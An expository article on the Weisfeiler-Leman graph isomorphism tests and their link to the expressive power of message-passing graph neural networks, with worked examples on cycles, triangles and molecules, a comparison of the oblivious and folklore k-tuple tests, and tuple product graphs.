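# The k-Weisfeiler-Leman test and graph neural networks on k-tuples of nodes

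## What standard message passing can tell apart

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input, such as atoms joined by bonds or people joined by friendships, and makes a prediction about the whole graph or about single nodes. Most such networks use message passing, in which every node repeatedly updates a vector of numbers using its neighbours' vectors. Older work on testing whether two graphs are the same explains how much structure message passing can detect. The relevant tests are named after Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman, whose 1968 paper began this line of tests. The Weisfeiler-Leman tests form a hierarchy indexed by k, the number of nodes that receive a colour together. The lowest test colours single nodes, and it distinguishes exactly the same graphs as ordinary message passing at its best.

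### Graphs, multisets and layers

A graph consists of a finite set V of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two different nodes. Nodes may have labels, such as the chemical element of an atom. The neighbours of a node v form the set N(v), and the degree of v is the number of neighbours it has. Two graphs are isomorphic if they are the same up to renaming the nodes, meaning that some one-to-one matching of their nodes preserves labels, edges and non-edges.

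A multiset is a collection in which order does not matter but repetition does, so {a, a, b} differs from {a, b}. The features of a node's neighbours form a multiset because the neighbours have no order and several may have the same features.

A message-passing network starts from a feature vector $h_v^{(0)}$ for each node and applies layers of the form

$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{COMBINE}^{(t)}\left(h_v^{(t-1)},\ \mathrm{AGG}^{(t)}\left(\lbrace\lbrace h_u^{(t-1)} : u \in N(v)\rbrace\rbrace\right)\right)$$

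where the double braces mark a multiset. AGG turns the neighbours' vectors into one vector, typically by a sum, mean or maximum. COMBINE merges the result with the node's own previous vector. Training sets the weights inside these functions, and all nodes share them, so renumbering the nodes changes nothing. For a prediction about the whole graph, a readout function takes the multiset of final node vectors and returns one output. Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, gives a slightly wider form in which the aggregate may also depend on edge attributes such as bond type.

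### Colour refinement

Colour refinement, also known as 1-WL, follows the same pattern with colours in place of vectors:

1. Give every node its label as its colour. If there are no labels, all nodes start with one colour.
2. For each node, write down the pair made of its own colour and the multiset of its neighbours' colours.
3. Replace each distinct pair by a new colour, using the same colour for equal pairs.
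4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the number of colours stops growing.

The example graph is a triangle a, b, c with a tail that runs from c to d to e. The numbers in the table are names of colours.

| Node | Neighbours | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| b | a, c | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| c | a, b, d | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| d | c, e | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| e | d | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Round 1 colours the nodes by degree. In round 2, node d gets a different colour from a and b, because its neighbours have colours 3 and 4 while theirs have colours 2 and 3. A third round renames the four colours but doesn't separate any nodes that share one, so the colouring is stable. Nodes a and b still share a colour, as they should, since swapping them leaves the graph unchanged.

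Comparing two graphs means running the procedure on both with one shared list of colours. *Breaking the Symmetries of Amenable Graphs* (2025) describes an equivalent method, which is to run it once on their union. If some colour occurs more often in one graph than in the other, the graphs are not isomorphic. For example, the triangle with a tail and a 4-cycle with one extra node attached both have five nodes, with degrees 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, so round 1 finds no difference. In round 2 the colour counts differ, because the degree-3 node has three neighbours of degree 2 in the first graph, but two of degree 2 and one of degree 1 in the second.

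The test never tells isomorphic graphs apart. Schwarzentruber (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks*, proves by induction that an isomorphism always maps a node to a node of the same colour, so isomorphic graphs end with equal colour counts. Equal counts do not prove that two graphs are isomorphic, however. On a graph with n nodes and m edges, the test stabilises in fewer than n rounds, and a good implementation takes O((n + m) log n) time (Grohe, 2021, *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*).

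The colour of a node v after t rounds encodes a tree of depth t, which Jegelka calls a computation tree. The root is v, its children are v's neighbours, its grandchildren are the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. The node v appears again among its own grandchildren, because each neighbour has v as a neighbour. Two nodes have the same colour after t rounds exactly when their trees of depth t match. The trees don't mark repeated nodes, so a walk around a ring looks the same as a walk down an endless chain.

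### Why no message-passing network goes further

If two nodes, in the same graph or in different ones, have the same colour after t rounds, then every message-passing network gives them the same vector after t layers. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, and Morris, Ritzert and colleagues (2018), in *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Neural*, proved this upper bound independently.

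The proof is by induction on layers. At the start, nodes with equal colours have equal labels, and therefore equal feature vectors. Now suppose the claim holds after t layers, and let v and v′ have the same colour after t + 1 rounds. By the definition of the colouring, v and v′ had the same colour after t rounds, and their neighbours had the same multiset of colours. By the induction hypothesis, v and v′ have equal vectors after t layers, and their neighbours have equal multisets of vectors. AGG and COMBINE therefore receive identical inputs for v and v′, so the two nodes also have equal vectors after t + 1 layers.

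If two graphs have equal colour counts, they have equal multisets of final vectors, so the readout returns the same value for both.

The argument holds for any AGG and COMBINE, so the bound applies to every choice of weights, and neither wider layers nor more training data can lift it. It requires that the starting vectors carry no information beyond the labels that colour refinement also receives, and that each node receive its neighbours' vectors as an unordered multiset. A network that gives each node a unique identifier breaks the first condition, and Jegelka reports that with enough depth and width such a network can compute any computable function of a connected graph. When judging a claim that a network exceeds 1-WL, it therefore helps to check the input features before the architecture.

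### How a network reaches the bound

A message passing network can separate only pairs of graphs that colour refinement separates, and it may not separate all of them. It loses information whenever one of its functions gives the same output for two inputs that colour refinement distinguishes. A function that never gives different inputs the same output is called injective. Xu and colleagues proved that with injective AGG, COMBINE and readout functions and enough layers, the network separates every pair of graphs that colour refinement separates. The network's vectors then correspond one-to-one with the colours at every layer.

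Different multisets of numbers can have the same sum, as in 1 + 4 = 2 + 3, but encoding each colour before adding can make the sum injective. If the possible colours are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and N is larger than the size of any neighbourhood, colour number z can be encoded as $N^{-z}$. With N = 10, the multiset {1, 1, 3} becomes 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.201. The zth digit after the decimal point is the number of times colour z occurs, and no digit overflows because there are fewer than ten neighbours. A multi-layer perceptron, the standard small neural network of alternating linear maps and nonlinear functions, can approximate this encoding.

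The node's own state needs separate treatment. If the layer simply adds it to the neighbours' sum, a node of colour 1 with one neighbour of colour 2 and a node of colour 2 with one neighbour of colour 1 both yield 0.11. Xu and colleagues multiply the node's own term by 1 + ε. With ε irrational the two cases can never coincide, because the encoded values are all rational and sums of them cannot cancel an irrational difference. Their Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN) has the layer

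$$h_v^{(t)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(t)}\left((1+\varepsilon^{(t)})\,h_v^{(t-1)} + \sum_{u\in N(v)} h_u^{(t-1)}\right)$$

where MLP is a multi-layer perceptron. Grohe gets the same effect by counting every neighbour twice, which leaves the node's own colour as the only one with an odd count. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) states the requirement in general form: injective aggregation alone does not attain 1-WL without an injective combination with the node's own state.

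Morris and colleagues reached the bound with a simpler layer, $\sigma(h_v W_1 + \sum_{u} h_u W_2)$, where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and the W are weight matrices. Their construction keeps the vectors of different colours linearly independent, so that one matrix multiplication can recover how many neighbours of each colour a node has. With the common activation ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0, the construction needs two layers for each round of colour refinement. Grohe points out that the size of this network is polynomial in n, whereas the proof through universal approximation may need exponentially large perceptrons. Both proofs fix a maximum graph size and then give a network that works up to that size. They show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them.

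Many popular layers fall below the bound. The examples here follow Xu and colleagues:

| Aggregation | What survives | Two neighbourhoods it merges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | proportions | {a, b} and {a, a, b, b} |
| Maximum | which elements occur | {a, b} and {a, a, b} |
| Sum after one ReLU layer without bias | less than the full multiset | {1, 1, 1, 1, 1} and {2, 3} |

If all nodes in a graph start with the same features, a mean layer gives every node the same vector regardless of the edges. In 2018 experiments on Reddit discussion threads with uninformative node features, networks with mean aggregation scored 50.0% on a two-class task and 20.0% on a five-class task, no better than random guessing. The sum-based network scored 92.4% and 57.5%. With node degrees as input features, mean aggregation could in principle recover the sum, but max aggregation could not.

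The digit encoding assumes features from a countable set, such as element types. For real-valued features, *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (2026) instead relies on a theorem that a sum of terms σ(Ax + b) is injective on multisets of bounded size for almost every A and b. The theorem requires σ to be analytic and not a polynomial, and the output to have 2D + 1 coordinates, where D is the intrinsic dimension of the data. The sigmoid function meets the condition on σ, but ReLU does not because it has a kink at zero.

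### One 6-cycle and two triangles

The usual example of two graphs that standard message passing cannot tell apart is a single cycle of length 6 and a pair of separate triangles, all without labels. Each graph has six nodes and six edges, and every node has degree 2. The graphs are not isomorphic, because only the first is connected.

Colour refinement cannot distinguish a six-node cycle from two disjoint triangles. All twelve nodes start with colour 1, and each has two neighbours. In round 1, each node's own colour and its neighbours' colours form the pair (1, {1, 1}), so all twelve nodes receive the same new colour, 2. In round 2, every node has the pair (2, {2, 2}), and all later rounds follow the same pattern. Both graphs therefore end with six nodes of one colour.

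A message-passing network repeats this pattern with vectors. Every node starts with the same vector h, aggregates {h, h}, and leaves the layer with the same new vector. After any number of layers, the readout receives six copies of one vector from either graph, so it returns the same output for both. If the network is used to classify graphs as connected or disconnected, it must get one of the two wrong. *A Short Tutorial on the Weisfeiler-Lehman Test and Its Variants* (Huang and Villar, 2022) concludes more generally that such networks cannot compute the number of connected components when all nodes start alike. They also cannot count triangles, since the first graph has none and the second has two.

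The failure also affects predictions about single nodes. Morris and colleagues consider a graph made of a triangle and a 4-cycle. All seven nodes receive the same colour, so no message-passing network can identify which ones lie in the triangle.

### What this costs with molecules

If the nodes are carbon atoms, the running example compares one molecule of cyclohexane, whose carbons form a ring of six, with two molecules of cyclopropane, whose carbons form rings of three. *Hierarchical Inter-Message Passing for Learning on Molecular Graphs* (2020) uses the pair in this way. 1-WL also fails to distinguish some connected molecules, so the problem can arise even in a dataset of single molecules, where two separate rings never appear as one entry. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) gives the example of decalin, which has two six-membered carbon rings that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl,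 which has two five-membered rings joined by a bond. 1-WL cannot distinguish these two molecules, although neither graph is regular.

The colouring splits the ten carbons in each molecule into the two that have three carbon neighbours, the four next to those, and the remaining four. Each class has the same kinds of neighbours in both molecules, and labelling the atoms by element doesn't help because all ten are carbon. The network therefore has to predict the same value for both molecules, whatever property it is trained to predict. Yet only bicyclopentyl has a bond, the one joining its rings, whose removal would cut the molecule in two.

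Standard message passing also cannot always tell whether two atoms share a ring. In decalin, the four carbons next to the ends of the shared bond all have the same colour, though two lie in one ring and two in the other. A model that scores a pair of atoms from their two final vectors therefore gives the same score to every pair of these carbons, whether or not they share a ring. *Path-Augmented Graph Transformer Network* (2019) tested this task on 5,769 molecules with at least two rings, and an ordinary graph convolutional network did not solve it perfectly. Its errors may reflect imperfect training rather than the theoretical limit, but the decalin argument holds however long a model is trained.

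Jegelka lists other properties that standard message passing cannot determine, including the length of the shortest cycle, the total number of cycles and whether the graph contains a clique of a given size. For molecules, a practical workaround is to compute ring sizes beforehand and add them to the atoms' features. The network still cannot distinguish more graphs than colour refinement can when it starts from the same richer labels.

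### Almost all graphs, and the exceptions

Colour refinement still identifies almost all graphs. Schwarzentruber notes that if two graphs with n nodes are drawn uniformly at random, the probability that the test fails on them goes to 0 as n grows. *On Weisfeiler-Leman Invariance* (2018) states that the test also distinguishes every forest, including every tree, and every graph with at most four nodes from all graphs not isomorphic to it.

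Regular graphs, in which all nodes have the same degree, are the systematic exception. If two unlabelled graphs each have n nodes, all of degree d, the argument for the 6-cycle also applies to them, because all nodes share one colour in every round and each has d neighbours of that colour. The test therefore fails on every non-isomorphic pair of this kind. Schwarzentruber shows two such graphs with 20 nodes of degree 3, the carbon skeletons of decaprismane and dodecahedrane. Only the decaprismane skeleton contains 4-cycles.

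Both facts can hold because regular graphs are a vanishing share of all graphs. But molecules are not drawn uniformly at random, so the "almost all" theorem implies little about a particular dataset. *Graph Isomorphism, Color Refinement, and Compactness* (2015) characterises the graphs that colour refinement can distinguish from every other graph, and gives a nearly linear-time test for them. In a graph that passes, some symmetry of the graph carries each node to any other node of the same colour. If every graph in a dataset passes, a stronger test cannot separate any more pairs of whole graphs in it.

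## Running the test on k-tuples

Colour refinement fails on some pairs of graphs because a node's colour records nothing about how that node relates to any other particular node. Stronger tests colour k-tuples of nodes. A k-tuple is an ordered list of k nodes in which nodes may repeat, so a graph with n nodes has $n^k$ of them. A graph with 6 nodes, for instance, has 36 pairs and 216 triples. The colour of a pair can record, for example, how many neighbours the two nodes share, which the colour of a single node cannot.

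*Isomorphism for Tournaments of Small Twin Width* (2023) notes that Weisfeiler and Leman's 1968 algorithm was the version for pairs of nodes. The version for single nodes is older, and Grohe traces it to a 1965 paper by H. Morgan on describing chemical structures for computers. László Babai recalls in *Graph Isomorphism in Quasipolynomial Time* (2015) that he and Rudolf Mathon introduced the version for k-tuples in 1979, and that Neil Immerman and Eric Lander independently found it while studying logics that can count. Two versions of the k-tuple test, both called "k-WL", are now in use, and they differ in power at the same k.

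### The procedure

Both versions follow the same steps:

1. List all $n^k$ tuples of each graph.
2. Give every tuple its atomic type as its first colour.
3. Compute a new colour for every tuple from its old colour and the colours of the tuples that differ from it in at most one entry.
4. Repeat step 3 until the number of colours stops growing.
5. Count the tuples of each colour in each graph. If any count differs, the graphs are not isomorphic.

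As in colour refinement, the two graphs must share one list of colours. Tuples with different colours never get the same colour later, so once the two graphs' colour counts differ, they stay different and the run can stop.

The atomic type of a tuple records which entries are equal, which are adjacent and what labels they carry. Grohe writes it as a string of bits, with two for each pair of positions (equal or not, adjacent or not) and one for each combination of a position and a possible label. In the earlier example of a triangle a, b, c with a tail from c to d to e, the triples (a, b, d) and (a, c, e) have the same atomic type, because in each triple the first two entries are adjacent and there are no other edges or repetitions. The triple (a, d, b) has a different type from (a, b, d), although it lists the same nodes, because the edge now joins positions 1 and 3. In general, two tuples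 have the same atomic type exactly when matching them entry by entry gives an isomorphism between the subgraphs their nodes induce.

In a graph without labels, a pair can have three atomic types: equal, adjacent, or different and non-adjacent. A triple can have 15. If the edges carry labels, such as bond types in a molecule, the atomic type records those too. Huang and Villar point out that the higher tests need no other change to handle edge labels.

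### The two update rules

Write **v**[w/i] for the tuple **v** with the node w in place of its i-th entry, and c for the current colour. The oblivious and the folklore test compute the new colour as follows:

$$\text{oblivious:}\quad c^{(t+1)}(\mathbf v)=\left(c^{(t)}(\mathbf v),\ \lbrace\lbrace c^{(t)}(\mathbf v[w/1]) : w\in V\rbrace\rbrace,\ \ldots,\ \lbrace\lbrace c^{(t)}(\mathbf v[w/k]) : w\in V\rbrace\rbrace\right)$$

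$$\text{folklore:}\quad c^{(t+1)}(\mathbf v)=\left(c^{(t)}(\mathbf v),\ \lbrace\lbrace \left(c^{(t)}(\mathbf v[w/1]),\ \ldots,\ c^{(t)}(\mathbf v[w/k])\right) : w\in V\rbrace\rbrace\right)$$

Both rules use the same nk colours. The oblivious rule groups them into k multisets, one for each position. The folklore rule puts the same node w into every position in turn, keeps the k resulting colours together as one vector, and collects the n vectors in a single multiset. Only the folklore rule therefore records which colours came from the same w. Reading off one position at a time from the folklore multiset gives the k oblivious ones, so at equal k the folklore test is at least as strong.

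For pairs, the difference is in counting common neighbours. Given a pair (u, v), the oblivious rule can count the nodes adjacent to u and the nodes adjacent to v, but not the nodes adjacent to both, because its two separate multisets don't record which entries come from the same node.

In both formulas, w runs over all n nodes, adjacent or not, so edges affect the colours only through the atomic types in step 2. At k = 1, the atomic type of a node is just its label, and every node collects the same multiset, the colours of all nodes. Neither formula therefore refines the initial colouring at k = 1, as *Provably Powerful Graph Networks* (Maron, Ben-Hamu and colleagues, 2019) observes. By convention, "1-WL" means colour refinement instead.

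Grohe avoids the special case by adding to each folklore vector the atomic type of the longer tuple $(v_1, \ldots, v_k, w)$. For k = 1, the test then counts each node's neighbours and non-neighbours of each colour separately. It distinguishes the same graphs as colour refinement, but it can also distinguish nodes from different graphs that colour refinement cannot. For example, colour refinement never separates a node of a 5-cycle from a node of a 6-cycle, although the first has two non-neighbours and the second has three. From k = 2 on, the extra item is redundant. *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman* (2018) explains that **v**[w/1] contains w and $v_2, \ldots, v_k$, while **v**[w/2] contains w and $v_1$, so the colours of these tuples already record how w relates to every entry of **v**.

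### The 6-cycle and the two triangles with k = 2

We can arrange the 36 pairs of each graph in a six-by-six table, with (u, v) in row u and column v. Replacing the first entry of (u, v) moves along column v, and replacing the second moves along row u. We label a pair E if its two entries are the same node, A if they are adjacent, and N if they are different and non-adjacent.

Every node in either graph has two neighbours, so every row and every column holds one E, two A and three N. Both graphs therefore start with 6 pairs coloured E, 12 coloured A and 18 coloured N. In round 1 of the oblivious test, every pair gets the multiset {E, A, A, N, N, N} from its column and the same multiset from its row. The three colours get new names but none of them splits, so the colouring is already stable. The counts are still the same in both graphs, so the oblivious test cannot distinguish them.

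Huang and Villar work through the same example in pictures. They start with two colours, one for adjacent pairs and one for all other pairs, including equal pairs, so their counts are 12 and 24. A reader who checks an implementation against their figures should expect that difference, but their verdicts are the same.

In the folklore test, an adjacent pair (u, v) collects six vectors, one for each node w. Each vector contains the colour of (w, v) followed by the colour of (u, w).

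| Choice of w | Two triangles | 6-cycle |
|---|---|---|
| w = u | (A, E) | (A, E) |
| w = v | (E, A) | (E, A) |
| the four other nodes | (A, A), (N, N), (N, N), (N, N) | (A, N), (N, A), (N, N), (N, N) |

Reading only the first letters gives {E, A, A, N, N, N} in both graphs, and so does reading only the second letters. That is all the information the oblivious test has. The vectors differ, because in a triangle the third node is adjacent to both u and v and contributes (A, A), while in the 6-cycle two adjacent nodes have no common neighbour. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these counts after round 1:

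| Colour after round 1 | Two triangles | 6-cycle |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 6 | 6 |
| adjacent, one common neighbour | 12 | 0 |
| adjacent, no common neighbour | 0 | 12 |
| non-adjacent, one common neighbour | 0 | 12 |
| non-adjacent, no common neighbour | 18 | 6 |

One round of folklore 2-WL therefore separates the two graphs, although not every pair of nodes contributes. Opposite nodes of the cycle get the same colour as nodes in different triangles, because in both cases each node has two neighbours and the two nodes have no neighbour in common. A difference in the count of one colour is enough to tell the graphs apart.

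### The same graphs with k = 3

With triples, the atomic types settle the matter before any refinement. Of the 216 triples in each graph, 96 repeat a node, and their types occur equally often in both graphs. The other 120 consist of three different nodes:

| Edges among the three nodes | Two triangles | 6-cycle |
|---|---|---|
| three | 12 | 0 |
| two | 0 | 36 |
| one | 108 | 72 |
| none | 0 | 12 |

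The 12 in the first row counts the two triangles, each in its six possible orders. The oblivious and folklore tests both start from atomic types, so both separate the graphs in round 0 when k = 3.

If k = n, the first colouring is enough to distinguish any two non-isomorphic graphs, because some tuples list every node exactly once and the atomic type of such a tuple describes the entire graph. Below n, a larger k gives a stronger test, but for every fixed k there are non-isomorphic graphs that the test cannot distinguish.

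### Why the index shifts by one

In the example, the oblivious test needed triples to do what the folklore test did with pairs. More generally, oblivious (k+1)-WL distinguishes the same graphs as folklore k-WL for every k ≥ 2, and oblivious 2-WL distinguishes the same graphs as colour refinement.

Schwarzentruber proves by induction on the rounds that the oblivious 2-WL colour of (u, v) after t rounds amounts to the colours that colour refinement gives u and v after t rounds, plus whether u and v are adjacent. This is true at the start. In the next round, the pair collects the colours of all pairs (w, v). By the induction hypothesis, each of these records the colour of w and whether w is adjacent to v, so together they amount to the colours of v's neighbours and the colours of its non-neighbours. The non-neighbours add nothing new, because they are what remains of the whole graph after removing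 the neighbours. Colour refinement uses the colours of the neighbours to update v. The pairs (u, w) do the same for u. A pair's colour therefore records two separate runs of colour refinement, and the only joint fact it records about u and v is whether they are adjacent.

The equality assumes that colour refinement receives the same edge labels as the pair test and keeps them apart. It fails for a common variant on weighted graphs that adds up the edge weights at each node. For example, a 4-cycle with weights 1, 3, 1, 3 and a 4-cycle with four weights of 2 both have a total weight of 4 at every node, so the variant cannot distinguish them. The pair test distinguishes them immediately because the atomic types of their pairs differ. *Weisfeiler-Leman Indistinguishability of Graphons* (2021) gives another pair of weighted graphs that oblivious 2-WL distinguishes but the summing variant does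 not. For molecules, a pair-based network may therefore outperform a message-passing network only because the message-passing network did not receive the bond types.

For larger k, Grohe proves that the oblivious colour of a (k+1)-tuple after t rounds carries the same information as its atomic type together with the folklore colours, after t rounds, of the k+1 k-tuples obtained by deleting one entry. For k = 2, the argument fixes u and v and lets w run over all nodes. The oblivious rule collects the colours of the triples (u, v, w) in one multiset. By induction, each triple's colour contains the folklore colours of the pairs (u, v), (u, w) and (v, w). The multiset therefore pairs the colours of (u, w) and (v, w) for each w, which is what the folklore rule needs to update the colour of (u, v). The oblivious test still loses the context when it replaces an entry, but the extra position keeps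 w in the triple, so a single colour contains the information that would otherwise be lost.

Grohe included this proof because he knew of no direct one in print, though the result was already known through counting logic. Formulas in this logic are built from equality, adjacency and labels, using phrases such as "there are at least p nodes x for which". With three variables, a formula can say that u and v have at least one common neighbour w. Cai, Fürer and Immerman (1992), in *An Optimal Lower Bound on the Number of Variables for Graph Identification*, state that the logic with k variables is equivalent to the (k−1)-dimensional test, meaning the folklore version. Immerman and Sengupta (2019), in *The k-Dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm*, give a more precise result that two k-tuples have the same colour after m rounds exactly when they satisfy the same formulas with k+1 variables and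 at most m nested quantifiers. In the folklore test, the k entries of the tuple act as k variables and the node w as one more. In the oblivious test, w replaces an entry and reuses its variable, so k-tuples correspond to only k variables.

Folklore k-WL and oblivious (k+1)-WL distinguish the same pairs of graphs once both tests are stable. This equivalence does not extend to individual colours, since one test colours k-tuples and the other (k+1)-tuples, or to individual rounds. Grohe shows that if folklore k-WL separates two graphs after t rounds, then oblivious (k+1)-WL does too. However, the folklore test may need one more round than the oblivious test. In the example, oblivious 3-WL separates the graphs in round 0 and folklore 2-WL in round 1. A network with one layer per round can likewise need an extra layer, so a comparison of two shallow networks should not rely on the equivalence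 alone. The oblivious test has to store n times as many colours to distinguish the same graphs.

### Translating "k-WL"

Machine-learning papers usually write "k-WL" for the oblivious test and "k-FWL" for the folklore test. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Relational* (2022) describes this as the custom in graph learning and follows it. In theoretical computer science, "k-WL" usually means the folklore test, as it does in *Recent Advances on the Graph Isomorphism Problem* (Grohe and Neuen, 2020).

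| Distinguishing power | Usual name in machine learning | Usual name in theory |
|---|---|---|
| colour refinement | 1-WL or 2-WL | 1-WL |
| folklore 2-WL = oblivious 3-WL | 3-WL or 2-FWL | 2-WL |
| folklore 3-WL = oblivious 4-WL | 4-WL or 3-FWL | 3-WL |
| folklore k-WL = oblivious (k+1)-WL, for k ≥ 2 | (k+1)-WL or k-FWL | k-WL |

A paper's field is only a hint about which test it calls "k-WL". *Pebble Games and Linear Equations* (2012) is a work of theory, yet its "k-WL" is the oblivious test. The machine-learning survey by Morris, Lipman and colleagues (2021), *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning*, avoids the ambiguity by using the names k-FWL and k-OWL. The reliable check is the update formula, which has one multiset of vectors in the folklore test and a list of k multisets in the oblivious test. If a paper prints no formula, its remarks about low levels usually show which convention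 it uses. 1-WL and 2-WL are equally powerful only in the oblivious numbering, and 2-WL separates a 6-cycle from two triangles only in the folklore numbering.

Otherwise, a reader could mistake one theorem about planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, for two theorems of different strength. Peltonen and Wattenhofer (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability*, report that 4-WL identifies every planar graph, meaning that it distinguishes such a graph from every graph not isomorphic to it. Grohe and Neuen report that the WL dimension of planar graphs is at most 3, where the WL dimension is the smallest k for which folklore k-WL identifies the graph. Both statements are the same theorem, due to Sandra Kiefer, Ilia Ponomarenko and Pascal Schweitzer. The numbers differ because Peltonen and Wattenhofer use the oblivious numbering, as they explain in a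 remark.

A reader who misses the remark and takes "4-WL" for the folklore test would colour 4-tuples where triples suffice, which on a graph with 100 nodes means 100 million colours instead of one million. The opposite mistake is more serious than wasted memory. Someone who finds the number 3 in the theory literature and then picks a network that a machine-learning paper describes as "3-WL powerful" gets the power of folklore 2-WL, which the planar theorem does not cover.

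## Building the product graph on which message passing matches the test

Like colour refinement, the oblivious k-tuple test computes a new colour from an old colour and the colours around it, but it works on k-tuples and collects k multisets instead of one. If the tuples become the nodes of a new graph, and each edge of that graph carries one of k labels, then the oblivious test on the original graph is colour refinement on the new one. Grohe traces this observation to a 1997 book by the logician Martin Otto. A network therefore needs no new kind of layer to have the power of the k-tuple test. *Expressivity-Preserving GNN Simulation* (Jogl, Thiessen and Gärtner, 2023) points out that the change of graph is a preprocessing step, and that an off-the-shelf message-passing library can then run on the new graph.

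### From tuples to nodes

The construction starts from a graph G with n nodes and a chosen k:

1. Create a node for each of the $n^k$ tuples.
2. Give each tuple its atomic type as its input feature, for example as a vector with a single 1 in the place reserved for that type.
3. For each position i from 1 to k, join two tuples by an edge labelled i if they differ in position i and agree in every other position.

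The result is the tuple product graph of G. Two tuples joined by an edge labelled i are i-neighbours, so (w, b, c) is a 1-neighbour of (a, b, c), and (a, w, c) is a 2-neighbour. Each tuple has n − 1 i-neighbours for every i, so the product graph has $k(n-1)n^k/2$ edges. If G has 6 nodes and k = 2, the product graph has 36 nodes and 180 edges.

The edges from step 3 contain no information about G, so the atomic types in step 2 must encode all of G's structure, including edge labels such as bond types. Real-valued node features can follow the atomic type, concatenated in tuple order.

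The edges have a compact description in matrices. The Kronecker product B ⊗ C replaces each entry b of the matrix B with the block bC. Let I be the n × n identity matrix and J the n × n matrix of ones. The adjacency operator for edges labelled i is

$$A_i = I\otimes\cdots\otimes I\otimes \underbrace{J}_{\text{place } i}\otimes I\otimes\cdots\otimes I$$

Its entry for two tuples is a product of k numbers, one per position. A factor I contributes 1 if the tuples agree in that position and 0 otherwise, while J always contributes 1. The entry is therefore 1 exactly when the tuples agree everywhere outside position i.

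This operator also links every tuple to itself, which matches the formula for the oblivious test, where w runs over all nodes, including the current entry. Grohe's version omits this self-link, which is equivalent to replacing J with J − I. Both versions are equally powerful because the update already includes the tuple's own colour.

No program has to store these matrices, which have $n^k$ rows. If the features sit in an array with k axes, multiplying by $A_i$ means summing along axis i and copying the sum back to every place on that axis. For pairs, one feature channel is an n × n matrix X, and the two operators turn it into JX and XJ. With H as the table of all tuple features, a simple layer on the tuple product graph is

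$$H^{(t+1)} = \sigma\left(H^{(t)}W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{k} A_i H^{(t)} W_i\right)$$

where the $W_i$ are weight matrices, one for each edge label, and σ is a nonlinear function.

Neither I nor J depends on the edges of G, so without its labels, the tuple product graph is the same for every G with n nodes. It is the k-fold Cartesian power of the complete graph on n nodes.

### A path with three nodes

For the path a – b – c and k = 2, the nine pairs fill a three-by-three table, with (u, v) in row u and column v. As before, E marks a pair of equal nodes, A an adjacent pair, and N a pair of different, non-adjacent nodes.

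| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | E | A | N |
| b | A | E | A |
| c | N | A | E |

Edges labelled 1 join cells in the same column, and edges labelled 2 join cells in the same row. There are nine of each. If the nine pairs are in the order (a, a), (a, b), (a, c), (b, a) and so on, the operators are

$$A_1=J\otimes I=\begin{pmatrix} I&I&I\\ I&I&I\\ I&I&I\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=I\otimes J=\begin{pmatrix} J&0&0\\ 0&J&0\\ 0&0&J\end{pmatrix}$$

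In round 1, the pair (a, b) collects {A, E, A} from its column and {E, A, N} from its row. The pair (b, a) collects {E, A, N} from its column and {A, E, A} from its row, so the two pairs get different colours. They should differ, because the first has an end of the path in position 1 and the second has the middle. After the round there are five colour classes: {(a, a), (c, c)}, {(a, b), (c, b)}, {(b, a), (b, c)}, {(a, c), (c, a)} and {(b, b)}. Swapping a and c leaves the path unchanged and exchanges the two pairs in each of the first four classes, so no later round can split them.

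For a triangle on a, b and c, the product graph would have the same 18 edges. The only change would be that the two cells marked N become A.

### Why the match is exact

A general message-passing layer on the tuple product graph has a separate aggregation for each edge label:

$$h^{(t+1)}_{\mathbf v}=\mathrm{COMBINE}\left(h^{(t)}_{\mathbf v},\ \mathrm{AGG}_1\lbrace\lbrace h^{(t)}_{\mathbf v[w/1]} : w\in V\rbrace\rbrace,\ \ldots,\ \mathrm{AGG}_k\lbrace\lbrace h^{(t)}_{\mathbf v[w/k]} : w\in V\rbrace\rbrace\right)$$

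The central theorem is that such networks have exactly the distinguishing power of oblivious k-WL for every k ≥ 2. Tuples with the same oblivious colour after t rounds have the same vector after t layers, whatever the weights. Conversely, for every maximum graph size n there is a network that gives tuples different vectors after t layers whenever their oblivious colours after t rounds differ. Grohe derives both directions from the corresponding results for colour refinement, and they also have short direct proofs.

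The first half follows by the same induction on rounds as for ordinary message passing, with one multiset for each edge label. Tuples with the same initial colour have the same atomic type, so they have the same input vector. If two tuples share a colour after another round, their vectors from the previous round are equal, and so are the multisets of their i-neighbours' vectors for each i. COMBINE therefore returns the same vector for both.

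The second half reuses the digit encoding that makes sums injective in ordinary message passing, with a separate coordinate for each edge label. A tuple with colour number z sends a vector along each edge labelled i, with $(n+1)^{-z}$ in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere. Coordinate i of the sum then encodes how many i-neighbours have each colour, so the sum determines all k multisets, and COMBINE can assign a different output to every combination of old colour and sum.

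To encode the colours on the path, we number E, A and N as 1, 2 and 3 and use base 10 for readability. The pair (a, b) receives 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.12 in coordinate 1 and 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.111 in coordinate 2. The pair (b, a) receives 0.111 in coordinate 1 and 0.12 in coordinate 2.

For whole graphs, the readout adds up one number per tuple. There are at most $n^k$ tuples, so the base has to be $n^k + 1$ instead of $n + 1$. The digits of the sum in that base then give the count of each colour. Two graphs get different outputs exactly when the oblivious test separates them.

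Grohe adds that one layer with fixed weights can be used in every round up to n, because the construction can keep the numbers for different rounds distinct. He states the correspondence using the version of 1-WL that also counts non-neighbours. That version gives each tuple information about all $n^k$ tuples in round 1, whereas in the oblivious test this information may take k rounds to reach it. The round-by-round match for individual tuples therefore holds with colour refinement, which counts only neighbours, although the two versions agree on whole graphs.

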